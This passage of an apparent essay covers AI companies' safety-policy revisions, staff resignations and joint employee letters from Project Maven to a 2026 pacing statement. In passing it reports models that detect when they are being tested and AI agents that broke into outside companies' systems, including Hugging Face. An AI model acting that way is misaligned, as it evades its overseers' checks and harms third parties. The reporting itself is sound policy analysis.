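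Anthropic's other reasons are stronger, because it could learn them only by trying to follow the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has emphasized how much effort the ASL-3 protections took and said that the highest level of security is not currently possible. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund, who work outside the company, largely accepted its justification, which is the kind of outside agreement the test requires.

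The timing of another change looks worse. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and removed the accompanying duty to make a positive case that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Engineers relaxed their standards for the shuttle's O-rings in much the same way. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model in question, so outsiders lost less than one might assume from the change in wording.

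Mowshowitz charges in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, but Williams and Freund agree that the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct that impression.

### How other companies revise their policies

Anthropic's safety policy changed in much the same direction as its competitors' policies. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety policies and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each important change, Zhu checked whether someone reading only the company's explanation of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

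| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
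| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation published |

A "moved" commitment survives only in another document or as a recommendation. Across all the revisions, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. Companies did not clearly announce 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

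OpenAI, for example, had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". It made this discretionary in the next version, and its list of twelve changes did not include this one. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from one of its thresholds and announced that it had "sharpened" them.

Anthropic is the only company that publishes marked-up copies of its safety policy showing every edit. It has done so for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up unilateral promises, but did not mention that it also dropped a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

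Zhu compares two explanations for gaps in a company's account of its changes. Diane Vaughan, who studied the *Challenger* launch, found that specialists in a large organization see only their own part of it. That would leave gaps, but they should not favor the company. The actual pattern fits better with older research on organizations that show outsiders their formal rules and say less about loosening them. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

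The figures are rough. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the checks on it, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' answers often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, though the main results held up with different models. The count also gives a trivial commitment the same weight as the promise to pause.

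### Coxon resigns and his colleagues agree with him

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic over its development of AI, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had spent three years researching how to train models, mostly at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not really grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would be as careful.

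In an interview for Mills's *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity vested, so he gave up money by leaving and had nothing to gain from the company's success. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticized both companies.

Coxon, who knew Anthropic only briefly, did not accuse it of breaking its rules, and he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. But he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He quit because of that pressure and because models were getting harder to monitor, partly because they now detect when someone is testing them.

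Two of Anthropic's safety leaders then supported him in public without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Hubinger admitted Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing what models think, wrote in a personal capacity that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, although researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

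Neither man had come to believe that the technology was safe, so Anthropic had not absorbed them in that sense. They resemble Hans Bethe, who worked on the hydrogen bomb and went on calling it a calamity. They also risk what James Thomson called domestication, and neither Hubinger nor Marks is known to have said what would make him leave. But unlike George Ball, who argued against the Vietnam War in private and told the public little while he was in office, Hubinger and Marks said publicly on X that their own employer had not solved its central problem.

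### Zarkesh on motivated reasoning

Zarkesh published his letter on November 26. At Anthropic, he worked on training models to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. Neither he nor Coxon ever held a safety job there, so their departures are better evidence about capability work at a safety-minded company than about safety work.

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, and his argument depends on their sincerity. Someone who thinks Anthropic will do more good than its competitors has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. Almost any decision that might make the company lose its lead then looks harmful, including decisions to be more careful. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much justification such decisions required.

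He adds that this gives Anthropic an incentive to think badly of everyone else, especially OpenAI and China. If OpenAI turned out to be reasonably trustworthy, Anthropic would have much less excuse for having sped up the race. The same incentive affects individuals. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may have done harm, and they are surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning colleagues with the same bias. Zarkesh writes that he did not see how motivated his own reasoning was until he left.

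He worries most about how this will affect negotiations. Every way of slowing AI development together will suit some companies better than others, and there will always be respectable objections to it. Even Anthropic may be unable to tell whether it objects on the merits. He saw OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining losses, with no assurance that competitors would do the same, as an act of good faith. He fears that Anthropic will find it hard to show its competitors similar trust.

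Coxon had independently told Mills that he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China at Anthropic. But the distrust of OpenAI began before Anthropic joined the race, since it was the founders' reason for leaving OpenAI. OpenAI has also given outsiders reason to distrust it, for example by breaking its promise to Leike's team.

Zarkesh's change of mind needs scrutiny too. He came to these views during three months of conversations with employees at other companies, people in AI safety and journalists. Those people may have given him evidence that he could not get inside Anthropic. He may also have begun to agree with them because he was spending time with them, as he thinks he did with his colleagues at Anthropic.

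### What Anthropic gave up

Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for some recent decisions, the largest of which was to delay pretraining its next model. On November 30, Amodei announced a postponement of at least six weeks, from November to January, because the company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better protection against theft than it could then provide. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

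Zarkesh writes that Anthropic has also moved many capability researchers to safety work. This may matter more than the delay, because extra time helps little unless people use it to work on safety.

Anthropic has also let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and reported in November that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The finding was useful to Anthropic's critics, which suggests that the evaluators' role is not merely cosmetic.

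The fourth step is an experiment in which, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait gives staff time to find out whether the model is trustworthy before it helps build its successor.

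Amodei is right that six weeks is a long time in this race, but the acceleration more than makes up for a delay of that length. Suppose METR's figure held for a year and the delay stopped all progress for those six weeks, which it does not. Anthropic would still do in the remaining 46 weeks what once took 92.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the company would have been ready to start in November. Archimedes, in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it normally would. Jacob Young replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. An evaluator with access to the company's training plans could settle the matter sooner.

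If the delay is genuine, it belongs with the other delays in this record and is longer than any the wartime atomic scientists achieved. It came nine months after Anthropic stopped promising to pause, so no rule required the company to slow down or would stop it from speeding up again.

### Why Anthropic slowed down

Amodei says the delay came from Anthropic wanting to hold itself to a higher standard. He denies that any safety or security incident, or a credible concern about one, caused it. But an incident can raise a company's standards without directly causing a particular decision. During the summer, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real companies' systems during tests, and Nolan reports that both developers paused some training to investigate. These incidents probably affected what Anthropic's leaders considered good enough.

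The timing is also consistent with staff pressure. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a statement in July calling for ways to slow automated AI development. Coxon's post attracted over 115 million views, and Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared within days of it. But no internal messages have come out showing such pressure, as they did at OpenAI, where employees pushed Greg Brockman to withdraw a donation. Amodei had also been working on AI risk since at least 2016, so his staff may have been pressing him to do something he already favored.

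The prospect of new laws may explain some of the delay. Lotz points out that power was about to change hands in Washington and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. A company that expects limits can gain by adopting some early and helping to write the rest. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements, including mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and limits on training that outpaces safety work. He opposed letting it weaken companies' liability for harm or, in most areas, replace stricter state laws. Expected regulation probably explains less of the delay than the incidents and the staff do, because Anthropic had already proposed binding rules in June, months before the elections.

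Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that OpenAI had slowed by a similar amount because of its own safety problems, and that Chinese companies were falling behind. If he is right, Anthropic lost less of its lead than a six-week delay would suggest. It would also have been roughly following its new policy, which recommends being more careful when the competition allows it.

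Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on November 19, raising $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. It announced the delay eleven days later, and its shares rose 15.9 percent that day. The timing counts against the cynical view that the delay was advertising, since an advertisement for the shares would have worked better before the sale. If executives feared that the news would put buyers off, they had a reason to announce it afterwards, but that would not explain why they decided on the delay. It is also hard to infer what investors thought of the delay from one day's price, because technology shares had been moving sharply for weeks.

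### A public company

Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* reports that the company's early staff came mostly from the AI safety community. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but people who join a company worth about a trillion dollars have more reasons to do so than the first recruits had.

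Some former allies have turned against Anthropic. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement outside its San Francisco headquarters. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center.

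It is too early to say how the listing has affected the culture. The struggles that Nolan's sources described came before it, and growth alone could explain them. Employees can now see every day how a decision affects their savings, which may make them less willing to argue for a costly delay. But once they are free to sell their shares, they can also afford to resign, which would make a threat to leave more believable.

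## Joint action by AI company staff, from Project Maven to the 2026 statement on pacing

A threat to resign is more effective when many colleagues make it together. Staff at AI companies have acted jointly since 2018, when Google's employees got the company to give up a Pentagon contract. They have mostly used open letters, which are easy for staff to sign and for managers to ignore.

### Google gives up a drone contract

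The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out people, vehicles and buildings in the vast amount of video its drones record. Google supplied some of the software under a contract reportedly worth at least $9 million. Most Google employees learned of this in early 2018. About 4,000 eventually signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. The letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen employees resigned.

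On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but would keep working with the military in other areas. That October Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some required certifications, so the principles may have been a convenient reason to withdraw.

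The employee protest reformed Google but not Maven. Leaked internal emails showed that managers hoped the Maven business would grow to $250 million a year, so they probably would not have given it up without pressure. Hundreds of academics also urged Google to leave Maven, but they did so in support of the employees' protest. The Pentagon replaced Google with other contractors, chiefly the data company Palantir, and by February 2024 the military was using Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

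### How the pledge ended

Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles on February 4, 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that countries were now competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google's 2026 deal with the Pentagon, over which Alex Turner resigned, would have been very hard to reconcile with the original wording.

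Google's pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Its decision to leave Maven lasted longer, because Google only had to carry it out once and the Pentagon continued without the company. The principles were on a web page that executives could edit without anyone else's consent.

They also had less to fear from their staff by then. Google had laid off about 12,000 people in 2023. In April 2024 it fired about 50 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and that spring some 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to drop its military customers, without success. Competitors had changed their policies too, with OpenAI deleting its ban on military use in January 2024. Employees who want a promise to last probably need someone outside the company who can enforce it. Otherwise they have to stay organized for as long as the promise matters, and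 many of the Maven letter's signers must have left Google by 2025.

### Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru co-led a small team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they pick up from their training text, and how easily people mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and how, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied in December that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says that it fired her.

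Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest over Timnit Gebru's departure. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologized for the doubts the episode had raised among staff, but the company did not take Gebru back. In February 2021 it fired her team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. The protest achieved little beyond later changes to Google's procedures for reviewing research and handling senior departures.

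The two protests at Google were similar in size, so size does not explain why only one worked. The Maven signers asked Google to give up a small contract, which managers could present as a matter of principle. To reinstate Gebru, executives would have had to admit that they had treated her badly and had been wrong about her paper, which criticized a technology that Google was building its business on. Her colleagues could also act only after she had gone. Google could do without one ethics specialist but not without thousands of engineers, and the engineers did not threaten to leave too.

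### A right to warn

On June 4, 2024, less than three weeks after the public learned of OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies for four commitments.

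| Demand | Company policy | California law since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of earned equity for it | OpenAI released most former staff just before the letter. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2026. | Contracts cannot stop certain employees from reporting dangers to officials. |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Some companies have internal hotlines. | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and report to their directors every quarter. |
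| Freedom to raise concerns in public, if trade secrets stay protected | Widely tolerated, with disputed exceptions | Not covered |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information once other channels have failed | No leading company is known to have agreed. | Not covered |

Staff had some part in SB 53, the law in the last column. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies publicly supported an earlier, stricter California bill that included protection for whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, then signed SB 53, by the same state senator, exactly a year later. In the meantime, an expert group that Newsom had appointed recommended whistleblower protection, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so the employees were one influence among several. Still, the Maven protesters never got a safeguard like this, which a company cannot repeal.

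SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

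These provisions do not protect contractors or most of the researchers who build the models, though California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. The provisions also do not cover disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR. The omission of evaluators matters after the October 2026 firings at OpenAI.

It is hard to say whether the law would help in a realistic case. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Someone whose warning was ignored could have taken it to the attorney general. But before the break-ins, that person might have struggled to show reasonable cause to expect 50 casualties or a billion dollars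 in damage.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Senator Charles Grassley, who had received a complaint from OpenAI whistleblowers in 2024, introduced it with members of both parties in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current ones, and let them report dangers to public safety or national security even where no law has been broken. Someone who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

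### The military letters of 2026

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening to punish Anthropic for refusing to allow "all lawful use" of its models, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the military use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. The letter addressed two competitors at once, whereas the Maven protest had led only Google to withdraw, and other companies took over the work.

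OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government broke with Anthropic. Within days Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording against the surveillance of Americans. The staff letter probably contributed to that change, but so did angry customers. The new wording is at best a weak safeguard, and outsiders cannot judge how much it restricts without seeing the whole contract. At Google, hundreds of employees asked Pichai in April to refuse classified military work, but the company signed its deal with the Pentagon anyway.

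Staff were not much less willing to sign letters in 2026 than in 2018, but companies risked far more by refusing the government. Google could leave Project Maven in 2018 and lose only a small contract. In 2026 executives had just watched the government label a competitor a supply-chain risk for refusing.

### Pacing the Frontier

The joint action with the broadest support across rival companies was the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Employees of several AI companies published it on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would allow people to "deliberately pace the frontier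 of automated AI development".

The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies may be safer if they slow down together, but one that slows down alone falls behind. Even if every company wants a slowdown and promises to slow "if the others do", each has reason to keep going unless it can see what the others are doing. The signers therefore asked for tools to verify a slowdown.

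The statement had 1,134 signers at first, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and more than 1,300 within a week. They included Dario Amodei, four of his cofounders at Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who now works there. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signers from Google DeepMind included its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who leads its safety and alignment work.

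Support varied widely by company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a count from the first evening that compared signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn. There were 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8 percent), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 at Google and its AI lab (1.9 percent). Elon Musk's xAI was notably missing. The staff totals are rough and include many people who do no research, but these shares are far below the roughly nine in ten OpenAI employees who threatened to leave with Altman in November 2023.

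Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence, called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it still understated the danger. He objected that it opens with the hope of a dramatically better future, though many experts see a serious chance that AI will destroy civilization. He argued that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it. Mowshowitz mostly agreed with him about the danger but defended the wording, because a statement that said "stop" would have lost many signatures.

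### Dissent or company policy

Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed the statement were publicly agreeing with their bosses, and Amodei could hardly be dissenting from his own company. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on June 4, almost eight weeks before the statement, and both companies endorsed the statement at once. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language and that he had already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

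At Google and Meta, by contrast, employees took a position that their companies had not taken, though having senior colleagues on the list must have made signing safer. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Some signers went well beyond the statement in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models, thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban.

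So the statement was both, and the balance depended on where the signer worked. I think it leaned toward policy, because it called for no action by the companies themselves. An executive could sign it and approve a new training run the same day. That invites a version of what James Thomson called domestication, in which leaders adopt their critics' language and carry on as before. The statement also gives the companies some legitimacy, since a company that publicly says it wishes it could slow down looks more responsible than one that doesn't.

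The executives' signatures still made it hard for officials to dismiss the worry as the view of a few anxious junior employees. Once a chief executive has said that pacing may become necessary, employees can ask how the company is preparing for it. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

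### What governments and companies did next

Politicians responded first with statements. A week later, Gottheimer (2026) backed the signers in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and called for mandatory rules. On September 4, three state legislators from New York and Illinois, Bores, Gounardes and Didech (2026), urged the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves immediately and let third parties verify it, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The employees had not made this demand.

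Eight days after that, and four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the rate at which they improved their models. By that evening, fellow chief executives Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed the essay or its general direction, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or a stunt before the elections.

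Amodei thought that if American companies slowed down alone by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes how he ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Governments might next agree to test models before release, then to limit how fast AI can improve itself, and finally to slow AI development in general.

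The White House held its own event on September 29. Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord calling for four layers of control at each company:

1. internal monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use;
2. an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
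4. a committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

In principle, this would give safety staff a route to the board that Leike lacked at OpenAI. But the accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not limit the speed of development, the subject of the July statement. Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start".

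The signers had asked for an international effort, and the closest thing to one is a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei credits the White House with taking steps to set it up. A hotline could help in an emergency, but neither country could use it to check how fast the other was training its models. Within the United States, the obvious candidate to check the pace of training is the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and testing. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the center's independence.

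Stronger measures are still proposals. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by November 20 California had unveiled plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and a revised bill in Congress treated self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

Only one of the five outcomes, a delay, can reasonably be said to have happened. Anthropic postponed its next large training run, but the July statement was at most one of several causes. The governments have not yet built the tools.

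### What numbers add, and where they stop helping

Nobody learned anything from Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos, and the project could spare him. People who act as a group avoid both problems. An employer can replace one objector within weeks but not several hundred skilled ones, and it cannot punish them all without drawing attention to the dispute. People who sign a joint statement also learn how many colleagues share their doubts. Schulman said he had signed because the statement would help to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Someone who believes they are the only doubter has good reason to keep quiet and protect their influence. That reason is much weaker when they know a thousand others share their doubts, so a joint statement can free people from the effectiveness trap.

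In 2023 OpenAI's employees said they would leave, and they had somewhere to go. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* did not say they would do anything if Washington ignored them. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they are aimed at the employees' own managers, and that this one was aimed at a government with no wish to give up control over an important military technology. The reader compared it to physicists' petitions against nuclear weapons. The comparison is a little unfair, since Leo Szilard's petition never reached the president and this one was on the news within hours. But the point about the target is a good one, because Google's staff could put pressure on Pichai in 2018 but not on the Pentagon.

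American law also complicates joint action across companies. It generally protects people who join to petition the government, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. Nine days after the chief executives endorsed a slower pace, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. Amodei wants the government to grant waivers for safety agreements. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind such a waiver, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Altman said OpenAI could start on safety without an exemption. That is true of work inside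 one company, but a shared limit on pace is the kind of agreement the suit challenges.

More than 1,300 people could sign the July statement because it left open when a slowdown should begin and who would decide. It named no event that would show it was time to slow down. Employees who think it is already time will have to persuade their colleagues again, and some of the executives will probably not sign the new request.

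## The argument over taking a safety job at an AI company

People who fear AI have argued for years about whether to join AI companies, where they could apply pressure from within. They have argued mostly in blog posts and comments, with very little data. But they disagree about a few fairly specific quantities, some of which matter much more than others.

### The case for joining

80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at AI companies and warns against most. Its guide favors research on controlling models, work on rules for releasing them, some policy research, and protecting them from theft. It advises readers to avoid jobs that make models more powerful, and jobs in marketing, fundraising and operations, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about them. Most such jobs mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI sooner. The employer matters more for some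 jobs than others. Protecting models from theft is probably useful even at an irresponsible company, but working in communications there is not.

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, by someone about to join a company's safety team, gives more detail on the research itself. Some experiments, such as tests of how people could supervise a model more capable than themselves, need unreleased models or a great deal of computing power. Insiders' findings also reach the product faster. An outside researcher has to hope that somebody at the company will read the paper, believe it and change the model. Inside the company, a manager's job includes persuading the people responsible, though this doesn't always work. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, working from outside may take too long.

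The same post points out that most promising lines of safety research began outside the companies. For example, the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. Access is therefore a strong reason to join for researchers whose experiments need the newest models, but a weak one for those with new ideas they could test on a small model. This reason has also weakened now that some outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

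*Ten people on the inside* extends the case for joining to companies whose leaders care little about the danger. It argues that ten worried employees with a tiny budget could still reduce the risk substantially, because researchers elsewhere could develop methods for them to install. Critics replied that almost every useful safeguard slows down someone else's work, which a company in a hurry will resist. OpenAI's Superalignment team had far more prestige than ten such employees would, and still could not get the computing power it was promised. But if the argument is even partly right, the first few safety researchers at a careless company matter more than a few additional ones at Anthropic.

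The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for AI safety, in 2025 to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future and wrote that no company has an adequate plan. But he would feel worse about a world without Anthropic, which he considers unusually likely to study dangerous behavior, share the results and support regulation. He also thinks a person can do good at a company that does harm overall. One reader called the post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same considerations differently.

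### Whether insiders keep their judgment

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, called people who expect to influence AI companies "deluded" and told them to quit. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she argued that one worried recruit cannot steer a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and competitors to beat, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". In 2016 she had favored placing safety-minded people at OpenAI, but she thinks such people lost their influence around the time of ChatGPT, when the companies found they had an extremely valuable product.

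One reader replied that, in their experience, insiders did not inevitably become corrupt. Evan Hubinger's case supports this, since he has stayed at Anthropic while publicly agreeing with Jacob Coxon about the danger. According to Stanciuc, the two men differed over whether the danger was a reason to stop working there. Elmore could answer that staying is itself the corruption, but then no insider could count as evidence against her claim. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that working at an AI company can bias people's reasoning without their noticing. Shaya Zarkesh did not notice how motivated his reasoning had been until he left Anthropic.

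Elmore considers silence a greater harm than anything safety staff do at work. People avoid warning the public because they have signed confidentiality agreements, hope for a job at a company, or defer to friends who have one. Another reader responded that having worked at a company gives people expertise and a better platform. Coxon's resignation illustrates the second point, since few people would have read the same warning from a stranger. The same reader thought the pressure to keep quiet was stronger among people who want jobs in AI policy, and that it was a reason for some people, but not everyone, to avoid the companies. It is hard to say whether the platform or the silence has the larger effect, because people who stay silent to remain employable leave no record.

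### Whether an insider could sound the alarm

Some people would join an AI company mainly to be there in an emergency. Joe Rogero, who advises engineers never to work at a frontier AI company, sympathizes with this plan but doubts it would work, for three reasons. Companies will probably restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, so a recent recruit may not learn of the danger. A whistleblower usually gets one chance before the company moves them away from sensitive work, which tempts them to wait too long. There may also never be a moment when the danger is obvious to everyone, because evidence that alarms an expert may not persuade a politician.

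Commenters on a similar post partly answered the problem of access by arguing that people who build models may see more than the safety team does, and that outsiders find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than someone employed to work on safety. Coxon was one such engineer, having worked on training models, but he warned about a danger that his employer's leaders had already acknowledged. No case so far shows whether a junior employee would learn of a hidden emergency in time.

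Rogero's worry about waiting too long is another example of the effectiveness trap. The best answer is probably to report smaller problems early, through channels that allow more than one report. Clearer legal thresholds than California's would help with the third problem.

### Whether safety work makes the problem worse

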